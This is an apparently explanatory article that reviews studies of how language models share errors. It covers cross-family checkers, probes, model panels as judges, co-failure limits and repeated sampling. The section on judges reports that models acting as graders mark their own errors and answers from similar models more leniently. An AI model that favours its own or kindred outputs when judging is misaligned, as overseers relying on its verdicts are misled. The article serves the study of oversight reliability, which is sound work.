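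The average similarity between responses from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o scored 0.81, and when asked to describe a range of iPhone cases, both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our". One model could have learned such phrases from another's output, but both could equally have learned them from the same advertising. Jiang and colleagues mention shared data and text generated by other models as possible causes, but say the exact causes are unclear.

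As with the leaderboards, the size of the effect depends on the baseline. Responses to unrelated requests have a similarity of 0.1 to 0.2, which makes 0.8 look remarkable. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that any two answers to the same request share a topic and a format. When they compared answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, the typical similarity was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of pairs exceeded 0.8. Pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the convergence remains under the stricter comparison.

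Neither team measured how similar people's answers to the same requests would be. Kim and colleagues cite Wenger and Kenett (2025), who found that models' responses to creative tasks resembled one another much more than people's did.

The best-known example in *Artificial Hivemind* is a request for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues saw two groups in the responses of 25 models, a large one comparing time to a river and a smaller one comparing it to a weaver. Schaeffer and colleagues repeated the request with 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. The river appeared in 80.5% of the 750 responses and the weaver in 13.6%. Other comparisons included sculptors, pickpockets and glaciers. They also tried 11 other topics, such as love and silence, and found that responses about time were among the least varied. The example therefore exaggerates how alike the models are in general,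 but on this topic a second company's model would most likely also have compared time to a river.

Schaeffer and colleagues also found that changing the prompt reliably produced more varied responses, whereas Wu and colleagues had found that it did little to increase variety within a model. One useful change may be to ask for several answers at once. In 132 of the 750 responses to the time metaphor prompt, the model offered several metaphors to choose from, and most of the different comparisons in the collection appeared only in those lists. Someone who wants a fresh idea may therefore do better to ask one model for ten suggestions than to ask ten models for one each.

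## A second model from another company: a test on true and false claims

People often recommend checking a model with one from a different company. *Judge Model Independence* (tianpan.co, 2026) says never to test a product's safety with a judge from the same family. But *Can I use the same model* (hamel.dev, 2025) says that even the same model is usually fine as a judge, and that what matters is how well its verdicts match human ones. In November 2026, Gorbett and colleagues tested whether using a checker from a different family helps.

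### Fifteen models, one set of claims

The test used 15 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, from five families: Gemma, Llama, Qwen, OLMo and GPT-J. The models ranged from 1.7 billion to 405 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Both models in every pair judged the same claims from each of five datasets. One dataset, Geometry of Truth, has short statements such as "Fifty-one is larger than fifty-two." Another, TruthfulQA, has answers to questions that often attract popular misconceptions. In the other three, the models checked a claim against a text, such as the claim that a film review was positive.

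Gorbett and colleagues obtained each model's verdict on a claim in two ways. The first was its text answer, measured as how likely it was to reply "yes" when asked whether the claim was true. The second was a probe, a small program that reads a verdict from the model's internal representations and is trained on claims labelled true or false. The simpler of their two probes averages the representations of true claims and of false ones, then checks which average a new claim's representation is closer to. The other uses logistic regression, a standard statistical method, to find the line that best separates true claims from false ones.

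They then measured false agreement, the share of false claims that both models accept. Comparing the two models' answers does not expose these errors.

### Less correlation, almost as many shared errors

With the simpler probe, the average error correlation was 0.36 for pairs from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families, but false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With the logistic probe, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35 and false agreement rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

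The design put cross-family pairs at a disadvantage because OLMo and GPT-J, which were less accurate than average, contributed only one model each and so appeared only in cross-family pairs. Without them, false agreement with the logistic probe was 8.4% for both kinds of pair. The simpler probe still showed a gain of about one point, but the gain was no longer statistically significant when Gorbett and colleagues compared only models of similar size.

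The choice of individual models mattered far more. On TruthfulQA, false agreement ranged from 1.2% for the best pair to 24.2% for the worst.

### Why accuracy can matter more than the maker

The two-checker formula, which adds the overlap from correlation to the overlap expected by chance, explains why the gain was so small. For same-family pairs, with the simpler probe and without OLMo and GPT-J, each part was 4.9% of false claims. For pairs from different families, the correlated part fell to 3.8%, but the chance part stayed at about 5%.

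A more accurate checker reduces both parts. The table shows the formula's results for several possible checkers, assuming that model A accepts 20% of false claims and using the correlations that Gorbett and colleagues measured with the simpler probe.

| Checker | False claims the checker accepts | Error correlation with A | False claims both accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same family, as accurate as A | 20% | 0.36 | 9.8% |
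| Other family, as accurate as A | 20% | 0.26 | 8.2% |
| Same family, more accurate | 15% | 0.36 | 8.1% |
| Same family, much more accurate | 10% | 0.36 | 6.3% |
| Other family, less accurate | 26% | 0.26 | 9.8% |

In this example, switching to a checker from another family helps about as much as cutting the checker's error rate from 20% to 15%. The advantage disappears if the new checker accepts 26% of false claims.

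This trade-off appears in the study's results. On Geometry of Truth, the pair with the least correlated errors had a false agreement rate of 4.9%, while the best pair's rate was 0.6%. On BoolQ, a set of passages with yes-or-no questions, the rates were 12.8% and 6.3%. The least correlated pairs combined weaker models, whereas the best pairs included at least one very accurate model.

Even so, a second model was useful. On average, disagreement between the two probes in a pair exposed about 40% of the false claims that the more accurate probe had accepted.

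### When two text answers agree

The family comparison relies on probes, but someone using a chatbot sees only its text. The models' text answers shared more errors than the probes did, partly because the models tended to say yes. In their text answers, pairs of models both accepted 30.2% of the false claims. Gorbett and colleagues therefore raised the threshold for a "yes" until the text answers accepted as many claims as the probes did. False agreement was then 13.3% for the text answers and 9.1% for the simpler probe. The probes' errors were at least as correlated as those of the text answers, so the probes did better because they were more accurate.

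With the same adjustment, 37% of the claims that a typical pair of models both accepted in their text answers were false on the worst dataset, compared with under 3% on Geometry of Truth.

These percentages depend on the share of claims that are false. Here every false claim came with a true counterpart, so half the claims were false. Suppose two models jointly accept 80% of true claims and 10% of false ones. If half the claims are false, 11% of those they both accept will be false, but if one claim in ten is false, the figure drops to 1.4%. The 37% is therefore a warning about hard material, not an estimate of how often two chatbots mislead someone in ordinary use.

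### Asking about a claim and its opposite

Measuring false agreement normally requires an answer key, but Gorbett and colleagues detected some of it without one by asking each model separately about a claim and its opposite. Their example pairs the claim that 61 is smaller than 72 with the claim that it is larger. Only one can be true, so a model that accepts both must be wrong about one of them. If two models both accept both claims, they have accepted the same falsehood. The rate of false agreement is therefore at least the share of pairs on which this happens.

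The check misses errors when both models wrongly accept that 61 is larger and reject that it is smaller. These answers are consistent, so we could not tell them from correct ones without knowing the truth. Suppose two models judge 100 pairs of claims and both accept the false claim in ten. If both also accept the true claim in six of those ten, the check finds six shared errors and misses four. Gorbett and colleagues prove that the verdicts alone cannot support a higher minimum number of shared errors. Swapping which claim is true in a missed pair would turn the shared error into a shared correct answer without changing any verdict.

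The check works best on models that answer yes to almost everything. It found 71% to 98% of the false agreement between text answers, depending on the dataset, but only 30% to 78% after the adjustment for answering yes too often. With the simpler probe on BoolQ, it found 5%. The claims in each pair must also be real opposites, because if both are true, two models can correctly answer yes to both. A user can try the check on a chatbot by asking the two questions in separate conversations, but consistent answers are only weak evidence that the chatbot is right.

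A probe's low confidence is another warning sign that can be used without knowing which of the claims being checked are true. Gorbett and colleagues ranked the claims that both probes accepted by how close the less certain probe was to rejecting them. In the least certain tenth, 23% were false agreements, compared with 10% of all jointly accepted claims. The second model added nothing to this signal, since the better probe's confidence alone was a slightly better guide than both probes' confidence combined.

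### Judges that favour models like themselves

A model's maker is only a rough guide to which mistakes it will make. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured the similarity between models directly from their answers to multiple-choice questions:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two models with the same accuracies would agree if their errors were unrelated and spread evenly over the wrong options. Suppose two models are each right on 80% of four-option questions. By chance, both would be right on 64% and give the same wrong answer on about 1.3%, so they would agree on 65.3%. If they actually agree on 80%, their similarity is (0.80 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or about 0.42. A score of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means complete agreement.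 The full measure uses the probability that each model gives to every option, so it also reflects the models' confidence. Like the random-guessing baseline of Kim and colleagues, it treats all wrong options as equally likely, which can make models look more alike than they are.

Goel and colleagues then had nine open-weight models judge free-text answers from 39 models to 8,707 hard questions. The judges marked each answer right or wrong without an answer key. Every judge gave higher marks to models more similar to itself, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and marks. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in the same family, as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On the multiple-choice version of the questions, Llama-3.1-70B got 51% right and Qwen2.5-7B got 41%.

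Much of the 0.84 correlation comes from accuracy, because good models tend to resemble good judges and also deserve higher marks. After Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, the correlations for the nine judges ranged from 0.35 to 0.65, and all were statistically significant. The effect also appeared with models from outside the judge's own family, so choosing a judge from another company doesn't necessarily avoid it.

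The higher marks may come from shared errors rather than favouritism. A judge with no answer key tends to accept an error it would have made itself, as in Kim and colleagues' grading test. Goel and colleagues also stress that they found only a correlation. To prove that similarity causes the higher marks, researchers would have to make a model less similar to the judge without making it less capable, and nobody yet knows how to do that reliably.

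Some evidence also suggests that judges prefer familiar text. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) asked judges from four open-weight families to choose the better of two responses. A Qwen judge may often prefer Qwen's responses because they are better, so the study compared how the same family's responses did with different judges. Each family's own judge favored its responses by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more than the other judges did. Responses were also more predictable to a judge from the same family, and controlling for this reduced the estimated family effect by 61%. The order of the responses was a more basic problem, since swapping them changed the winner in 55% of cases.

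Commercial models can show a similar bias. In *Play Favorites* (2025), GPT and Claude judges tended to give higher scores to other models from their own family, while Llama and Mistral judges did not. The bias can be stronger when a model checks itself. *Verification Mirage* (2026) had six models judge known wrong answers to questions about medical images. Every model accepted its own errors more readily than other models' errors, even after the analysis adjusted for each judge's leniency.

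### From fixed claims to free answers

Gorbett and colleagues' models judged short, fixed claims with their reasoning turned off. Lu, Teehan and colleagues found a clearer advantage for cross-family checking in *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025), which tested 37 open-weight models on nine kinds of task. The checkers read each full solution and reasoned about it before giving a verdict. The researchers measured a checker's value as the gain in accuracy from keeping only the solutions it accepted. If a solver is right 60% of the time and 75% of the accepted solutions are right, the gain is 15 points.

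Gains were smallest when models checked their own work and usually largest when they checked another family's. The more alike two models' solutions were, the more readily one accepted the other's mistakes. This could explain the difference from the test on fixed claims, because a wrong solution may look convincing to a model that reasons in the same way, whereas a bare claim contains no reasoning. Part of the advantage may also come from the fact that a strong family's models have more mistakes to catch in a weaker family's solutions than in their own family's.

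Checkers also helped more with mathematics and logic puzzles than with factual recall. A completed Sudoku is much easier to check than to solve, but checking a fact takes about the same knowledge as supplying it. The smaller gains are more relevant to the factual questions people often ask chatbots.

A second model can also help without giving a verdict. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (Gorbett and Jana, 2026) measured how improbable one model's answer was under a second model. On MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, this score ranked a wrong answer as more suspect than a right one 73% of the time on average, compared with 59% for the first model's own uncertainty. On trivia questions, the first model's own uncertainty was often just as good. All the models were small, with at most 8 billion parameters.

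None of the experiments by Gorbett and colleagues, Goel and colleagues or Lu and colleagues included the closed commercial flagship models that most users would compare, and the direct evidence on commercial models is thinner. On the difficult science questions in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, GPT-4.1's wrong answers matched those of two smaller Claude models significantly more often than chance would predict. GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the same wrong option on 10 of the 15 questions they both missed. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so on 10 of 14. Chance would have produced about five matches in each case.

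*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested commercial models as reviewers of longer work. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts in Korean, then inserted 150 errors into them. Two separate reviews by Claude found 43% of the errors, while one by Claude and one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 found 57%. But two GPT-5.4 reviews found 52%, not significantly fewer than the mixed pair, so the gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer than Claude rather than from using two different models. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model, was no better than Claude at reviewing Claude's work.

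The best reviewer also depended on the material. Claude scored highest on its own code but lowest on the tutorials. Song did not test these differences for statistical significance. A program identified which errors each review had found by searching for Korean keywords, so it may have missed some that Claude found, because Claude wrote many of its reviews in English.

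## Nine models as judges: how many independent votes?

If a second model misses many of the first one's mistakes, a user might add a third, or a ninth. Developers already have panels of language models grade text and take the majority verdict. In May 2026 Kohli, a researcher at Apple, measured the information in such a panel and found that nine models provided about as much as two independent ones would.

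### Nine models and a hundred people

The panel had two models each from OpenAI and Meta and one each from Anthropic, Google, Alibaba, Mistral and DeepSeek. Each model read pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. For instance, if the first sentence is "A man is playing a guitar on stage", "A man is performing" follows, "The stage is empty" contradicts it, and "The man is famous" does neither.

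The questions came from ChaosNLI, a collection in which 100 people labelled every sentence pair. Kohli treated the most popular label as the right answer. The main test used 1,000 questions from MNLI, divided equally between those on which people disagreed little, moderately and strongly. Two further tests used 1,000 questions each, one from SNLI, which has the same task, and the other from AlphaNLI, where the model picks the more plausible of two explanations for what happened.

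### From nine votes to 2.18

The effective number of votes comes from survey statistics. If k errors are equally variable and have an average correlation of φ, their average has (1 + (k − 1)φ)/k times the variance of a single error. For n independent errors, the factor is 1/n. Setting the two equal gives:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Kohli recorded whether each model was right or wrong on every question and calculated the error correlation for each of the 36 pairs. The average was 0.391, so the nine models were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, independent votes. The same formula gives nine votes when the correlation is 0 and one vote when it is 1.

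The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of the MNLI questions, against 71.8% for its best member, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B. On SNLI, Claude Sonnet 4.5 alone scored 84.2% and the panel 77.7%. On AlphaNLI, the best member scored 91.2% and the panel 88.7%. These comparisons somewhat favour the single model, because Kohli needed the answer key to identify the best one.

The table shows how often the MNLI majority was right for each way the votes could divide between two labels. (On the other 111 questions, the models used all three labels.)

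| Votes | Questions | Majority right | Prediction for independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9–0 | 319 | 90.9% | almost 100% |
| 8–1 | 178 | 78.7% | 99.9% |
| 7–2 | 132 | 62.9% | 99.1% |
| 6–3 | 144 | 64.6% | 94.4% |
| 5–4 | 116 | 46.6% | 72.1% |

Agreement was still informative, since the majority was right on only 63.1% of the questions where the models disagreed. But all nine models were wrong on 51 questions, a co-failure rate of 5.1%, and on 29 of those they gave the same wrong label. Nine independent models, each with a 68% chance of being right on every question, would almost never all be wrong.

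### Shared difficulty or shared error

Some overlap is unavoidable because some questions are harder for every model. To estimate how much this matters, Kohli divided the questions into three groups by how much people had disagreed about them. For each model and group, Kohli measured how often the model gave each label for each correct label. A simulation then drew nine votes per question independently at those rates, and repeated this 10,000 times.

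The simulated models were as accurate as the real ones and found the same groups of questions hard, but had no other tendency to fail together. Their majority vote would have been right about 94% of the time, 22 percentage points more than the real panel's. By Kohli's estimate, shared difficulty explained 6.8% of that gap, or 13.5% when the questions were split into ten difficulty groups instead of three. In a separate test, Kohli shuffled each model's errors among questions of similar difficulty, and the average correlation between models' errors fell from 0.391 to 0.060.

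Both tests measure difficulty by how much people disagree, which may not match what is difficult for models. If people find a question easy but its wording misleads most models, the simulation treats the overlap as shared error. That makes sense for someone choosing a checker, because a person could catch the mistake and another model probably couldn't. But it also means the 22 points don't explain why the models err together. One clue is that the models overused "contradiction". It was the right answer to 16.5% of the questions, but the models wrongly chose it in about half of the cases where all nine failed.

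### More models and cleverer weighting

As a panel grows, its effective number of votes approaches 1/φ, which is 2.56 here. Panels of five averaged 1.96 effective votes, and adding the other four models raised that by only 0.22. For six of the nine models, removing that model alone would have made the majority slightly more accurate. The largest gain, 1.3 points, came from removing Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its accuracy was about average, but its errors correlated at 0.60 with Claude's and 0.52 with GPT-4o's.

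Using models from different companies helped little. The average error correlation was 0.39 between models from different companies and 0.44 between models from the same company, and the three most correlated pairs were all from different families. When Kohli kept only the best model from each family, the remaining seven were worth 1.93 independent votes, fewer than the 2.09 for an average panel of seven. The best models tended to fail on the same hard questions.

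Giving more weight to the more accurate models raised the panel's MNLI score only from 72.0% to 72.2%. Another method, which estimates each model's typical errors from the votes alone, lowered the score to 70.7%, probably because a wrong majority can make the models that are right look unreliable. A third method, which weights models by their error correlations, gained 1.4 points on RewardBench, a test of choosing the better of two chatbot replies, but lost 2.5 points on AlphaNLI. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more correlated and reduced the panel to 1.94 effective votes.

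### Ten people for comparison

Kohli estimates that ten people would count as 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, depending on the dataset, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for the nine models. By the formula, these figures imply that the correlation between errors is 0.08 to 0.16 for people and 0.33 to 0.39 for the models.

Kohli simulated the group of ten people in this comparison by drawing ten labels at random from the 100 available for each question. This approximates a group of strangers better than a group of colleagues with the same training. The comparison also favours people because the most popular human label is the right answer by definition, so a mistake that most people make would count as correct.

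A higher effective number of votes also doesn't necessarily mean better answers. Suppose the panel gains a tenth member that picks labels at random. Its errors are uncorrelated with those of the other nine, so the average correlation falls to 0.313 and the effective number of votes rises from 2.18 to 2.62. A tenth model as correlated with the nine as they are with each other, on average, would raise it only to 2.21.

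### Questions without one right answer

The official answers are majority opinions, often about ambiguous sentences. Of the 51 questions that all nine models missed, 36 were in the third that people disagreed on most. On 22 of the 51, fewer than half of people chose the official answer. On average, 35% of people chose the panel's answer, so some of these "errors" are reasonable minority readings.

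Ambiguity doesn't explain most of the overlap, though. On the 179 questions where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine models were still equivalent to only 2.67 independent votes. On RewardBench, where majority opinion doesn't determine the right answers, they were equivalent to 1.99.

*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, September 2026) followed up with 32 mostly newer models from ten companies, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. On the same three datasets, all 32 together were worth 1.97 to 2.23 independent votes. These figures imply an average error correlation of 0.43 to 0.49, higher than in Kohli's panel. Newer models may make more similar errors, but the larger panel also had up to five models from one company, which could raise the correlation too.

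Li and colleagues then compared the models with the full range of human opinion instead of only the most popular label. If 60 of 100 people choose one label, 30 another and 10 the third, scoring against the most popular label treats both minority labels as equally wrong, although one has three times as much support. They calculated that 2.3 to 3.8 randomly chosen people, depending on the dataset, would reproduce the split among the 100 as closely as the 32 models did. A second measure, based on how varied the models' departures from human opinion were, gave 4.2 to 6.5. So the figure of about two votes applies to questions scored against a single right answer, but 32 models were worth far fewer than 32 people on every measure.

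The choice of models mattered more than their number. Li and colleagues started with the five or seven most accurate models and replaced one or two with weaker models whose errors were less similar. On all four datasets they tried, some of these swaps made the panel more varied and raised its accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 points. They chose and tested the panels on the same questions, so the gains could be smaller on new ones.

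### Panels that did better

Panels became popular partly because of earlier work that compared them with single judges in other ways. In *Replacing Judges with Juries*, Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024) had Claude 3 Haiku, GPT-3.5 and Cohere's Command R grade answers to factual questions against a reference answer. As a panel, the three small models agreed with human graders more closely than the much larger GPT-4 did, and cost less than a seventh as much. The panel's scores were also less biased toward particular models.

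Kohli describes this as a comparison with the average judge, but Verga and colleagues also report each member's results. On two of the three main question sets, the panel agreed with people more closely than any member did. On the third, Haiku did slightly better than the panel. GPT-4 did poorly partly because of its instructions. On one set, telling it not to overthink raised its agreement with people from 0.63 to 0.73, compared with 0.76 for the panel, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

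A panel at Amazon did well despite having few effective votes. In *SynthAVE*, Scarinci, Negri and colleagues (2026) asked seven models, each with three different prompts, whether product descriptions supported statements such as "the colour is silver". The resulting 21 judges were worth only about 2.6 effective votes, but no single judge did better than the panel. An expert checked 100 unanimous verdicts and overturned none, which is consistent with a true error rate of up to about 3%.

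The panel's overall accuracy of 95% is less certain, because Scarinci and colleagues accepted most labels without human review when the panel agreed with them. Still, unanimous verdicts were clearly more reliable here than in Kohli's test, even though the effective number of votes was similar. Whether a description mentions a silver finish is usually less open to interpretation than whether one sentence follows from another.

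Such wins over the best member may be uncommon. Kim (2026), in *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?* (not the Kim of the leaderboard study), tested majority votes among three models on three benchmarks. The vote beat the strongest of the three in only 10%, 5% and 0.6% of combinations.

*Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (Hirsch, Raab and colleagues, 2026) reports an even lower effective number. Five small models judged whether Linux software packages involved cryptography, and together they were worth about 1.6 independent evaluations. But Hirsch and colleagues calculated this from how often the models voted alike, whether they were right or wrong. Five perfect models would always agree and so count as a single evaluation, which means the result isn't comparable with Kohli's. At first, the panel was 73% accurate and its best member was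 76% accurate. After the team improved the prompts, the panel and its new best member were both 85% accurate.

### When one vote decides

An average can hide cases where an extra check is useful. In *Blind to the Pivotal Vote*, Shu (2026) had seven models judge whether 3,241 programs were correct, then replaced one randomly chosen model's vote with the result of running about a fifth of the program's available tests. The effective number of votes hardly changed, from 2.61 to 2.57, but accuracy rose from 82.4% to 84.3%.

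The whole gain came from the 16.2% of programs on which the models had split 4–3, because replacing one vote can't overturn a larger majority. Accuracy on the 4–3 programs rose by 11.2 points. Using the tests to decide every 4–3 split raised overall accuracy further, to 85.6%.

The tests helped because they were more accurate than the panel on close votes, where they were right 82% of the time and the panel was right 62% of the time. They were not especially independent, since their errors correlated with the models' errors about as strongly as the models' errors did with one another. The majority also did poorly on close votes in Kohli's MNLI test, where it was right less than half the time on 5–4 splits, so those splits are a good place to use a careful outside check.

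Checking only close votes misses many errors. In Shu's experiment, 370 of the panel's 569 mistakes came with majorities of at least 5–2. The best single model was right 87.2% of the time and the tests alone 87.6%, so both beat every version of the panel. Shu defined a correct program as one that passed the full set of tests, so the smaller set could never reject a correct program, an advantage that other checks may lack.

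### One model asked fifty times

Some users ask the same model a question several times and trust an answer that recurs. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* tested this using runs by 53 participants in a graduate computer science course, who put each question to a model 50 times. In 77% of cases, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer to a difficult science question at least 80% of the time. These consistent answers were wrong 48% of the time, only slightly less often than its majority answers overall (52%).

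Some of this consistency came from the order of the options. When the researcher shuffled them, GPT-4.1 kept the same majority answer on only 56% of the questions. Consistency was a better sign of correctness for the smaller GPT-4.1 mini when it reasoned step by step, since its highly consistent answers were wrong 28% of the time. In a simulation, stopping once the answers converged gave the same accuracy with 60% fewer samples.

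A small check on three Claude models, with ten answers to each of 48 science questions, found a similar problem. Claude Opus 4.7 was the most consistent of the three, but its highly consistent answers were wrong 36% of the time, compared with 20% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Asking GPT-4.1 as well would have exposed only some of the mistakes, because it often chose the same wrong option as the Claude models. On one question, all four models chose D while the answer key had B, but the key may be wrong.

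## When combining models helps: two studies with different answers

Two studies from the summer of 2026 reached different but compatible conclusions about whether combining models helps. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers and concluded that combining them rarely beats using the best one. *LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) used models from four families to raise accuracy on a set of competition problems from 36.7% to 56.7%. The findings are compatible mainly because Chen usually compared the combination with the best single model, while Liu compared it with one model asked many times.

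### A limit on every vote

A majority vote returns an answer that at least one of the models gave, and so does a router, which sends each question to the model it predicts will do best. If every model gets a question wrong, neither method can return a right answer. The accuracy of any such method is therefore at most 1 − β, where β is the co-failure rate, the share of questions that every model gets wrong.

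A system would reach this limit only if it chose a right answer whenever any model had given one. Its lead over the best single model would then equal that model's error rate minus the co-failure rate. On MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, the best model in Chen's study was wrong on 16.4% and all 67 models were wrong on 5.2%, so no vote or router could have beaten the best model by more than 11.2 percentage points. A company could do this calculation on a sample of graded questions before paying for several models. The limit doesn't apply to a system that reads all the answers and writes a new one, because the new answer could be right when all the others are wrong.

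### Why pairs of models don't reveal it

Most measures of model similarity, including the effective number of votes in Kohli's panel, start from the error correlations between pairs of models. Chen proves that these correlations can't determine the co-failure rate of three or more models. The proof uses an example like this one, in which models X, Y and Z face four equally common types of question.

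| Type of question | Models that are wrong in pool 1 | Models that are wrong in pool 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First | None | X, Y and Z |
| Second | X and Y | Z |
| Third | X and Z | Y |
| Fourth | Y and Z | X |

In both pools, each model is wrong half the time and any two models are both wrong a quarter of the time, so every pairwise correlation is zero. But the models in pool 1 are never all wrong on the same question, while those in pool 2 are all wrong on a quarter of the questions. Pools of only two models couldn't differ this way, because the models' error rates and correlation determine how often both are wrong.

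A low co-failure rate doesn't guarantee an accurate majority vote either. If these are yes-or-no questions, the majority in pool 1 is right only a quarter of the time, even though at least one model is always right. The majority in pool 2 is right three quarters of the time, the highest accuracy possible with its co-failure rate.

The gap between correlations and co-failure also appears in real data. Chen used a Gaussian copula, a standard statistical model, to predict from pairwise correlations how often all 67 models would fail the same MATH-500 problem. The prediction was 2.3%, but the actual rate was 5.2%. A simpler version that used only the average correlation was accurate for pairs of models but became steadily worse as the pool grew. Chen attributes these errors to a few problems that every model fails, which pairwise correlations give too little weight. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing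 Model* (Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu, 2026) had used the same kind of statistical model to derive a lowest possible error rate for a group of models. Chen's result suggests that this rate is too optimistic.

### Co-failure by subject and format

| Test | Models | Questions | Missed by every model | Co-failure rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (MATH-500) | 67 | 330 | 17 | 5.2% | 3.0–8.1% |
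| Competitive programming | 18 | 63 | 5 | 7.9% | 2.6–17.6% |
| Graduate science, free response | 18 | 79 | 10 | 12.7% | 6.2–22.0% |
| Graduate science, multiple choice | 52 | 130 | 0 | 0% | 0–3% |

The intervals are wide because there were so few questions that every model got wrong, and the mathematics rate may be too high. Liu had one model, Qwen3-235B, try each of the 500 problems in MATH-500 twelve times, and it solved all but seven at least once. It therefore solved at least ten of the 17 problems that all 67 of Chen's models got wrong, although Chen's pool included a version of Qwen3-235B. Twelve attempts give a model an advantage over one, but Chen's pool had 67 models. Differences in grading, or in how much the models could write, may explain part of the gap. For example, if a grader rejects right answers because of their form, it can seem that no model solved the problem.

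The programming result is less vulnerable to this problem. Chen kept only tasks for which the grader accepted a known correct solution, then ran the models' programs on a median of 20 tests per task.

The science questions come from GPQA, the difficult set on which GPT-4.1 and Claude often chose the same wrong options. Chen removed the options and had five language models decide by majority vote whether each free-form answer matched the official one. The co-failure rate depends heavily on this rule, falling to 3.8% if one judge's approval is enough and rising to 24.1% if all five must approve. Even the most lenient rule leaves some questions that all 18 models missed, whereas the multiple-choice version had none. Without the options, average accuracy among the 11 models that took both versions fell from 66% to 51%.

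Multiple choice partly hides co-failure, because models can guess the right answer. If 18 models knew nothing and guessed at random among four options, at least one would be right on more than 99% of the questions. No vote or router could take advantage of this, because nothing would distinguish the models that guessed correctly from the others. The limit of nearly 100% would therefore be a poor guide to what a combination could achieve.

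Multiple choice doesn't always bring co-failure close to zero, either. In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) gave twelve models 3,076 multiple-choice medical questions, and all twelve got the same 107 (3.5%) wrong. Given how accurate the models were, random guessing on the questions they didn't know would almost never produce so many shared failures. Tempting wrong options or faulty answer keys are more likely causes. Removing the options from the three question sets that could be asked without them cut average accuracy from 82.3% to 50.9%. People usually ask chatbots questions without supplying options, so the free-response results are closer to ordinary use.

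### Choosing a model for each question

Choosing the best answer from among the models could improve accuracy most on the multiple-choice science questions. The best single model answered 84.6% of them correctly, and every question had at least one correct answer among the models, so the possible gain was 15.4 points. To achieve all of it, a system would have to know which model to trust on each question.

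Chen tested four routers, though only on a pool of 15 models and an easier mix of questions. The best router scored 90.6%, compared with 90.1% for always using the best model, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Two others did worse than the best model. The fourth, GPT-5 mini, was given each question and a summary of every model's strengths, and it chose the best overall model every time. Chen concludes that it is hard to predict from a question's wording which leading model will get it right. No router was tried on the science questions, so we don't know whether one could gain the 15 points.

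Choosing among models may be easier after they have answered. Kallem (2026), in *Learning to Trust the Crowd*, trained a program to choose among the answers of three small open-weight models, using clues such as how similar the answers were and how coherent the reasoning looked. The program's choices were right on 60.3% of the test questions, compared with 55.6% for the best single model and 52.2% for a majority vote. But the program was trained on thousands of graded questions from the same four benchmarks as the test questions, and someone asking a chatbot a new question doesn't have that kind of training data.

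### Four models, or one model asked twelve times

Liu's most striking result comes from the 30 problems of AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition. Qwen3-235B attempted each problem twelve times, and its most common answer was right on 11 of the 30, or 36.7%. DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi K2.5 each attempted every problem once, without seeing Qwen's solutions or one another's. The system returned whichever of Qwen's answers had the most support from the other three models. Ties went to Qwen's most common answer.

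This raised the score to 17 problems, or 56.7%. The system could not have done better, because Qwen had never found the right answer to the other 13. A majority vote among the four models' own answers was right on 21 problems, or 70%. Having Qwen score its own twelve solutions from 0 to 10 and taking the highest-rated one gave only 30%, less than taking its most common answer.

Asking one model repeatedly helps less than combining different models because one model tends to repeat its mistakes. Across five benchmarks, Liu found an average error correlation of 0.68 between repeated answers from one model, 0.52 between three Qwen models of different sizes and 0.47 between models from different families. About three quarters of the drop therefore came from using different models within a family, and the rest from using different families.

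The large gain did not carry over to the next year's competition. On the 30 problems of AIME 2025, the other models' votes raised Qwen's score by two problems, and they added nothing when DeepSeek wrote the twelve candidate solutions instead. On GPQA, the gain over Qwen's most common answer was 2.6 points, from 33.3% to 35.9%, which could be due to chance on 198 questions.

### When everyone gives the same wrong answer

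Liu defines the shared-error floor as the share of questions on which every model gives the same wrong answer. It can't exceed the co-failure rate, which also counts questions on which the models give different wrong answers.

Liu's formula for the floor uses four numbers. M is the number of models, a their average accuracy, r the average error correlation, and s the probability that a wrong model gives the most common wrong answer. With k = 1/r − 1:

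floor = s^M × [(1−a)k / k] × [((1−a)k + 1) / (k + 1)] × … × [((1−a)k + M − 1) / (k + M − 1)]

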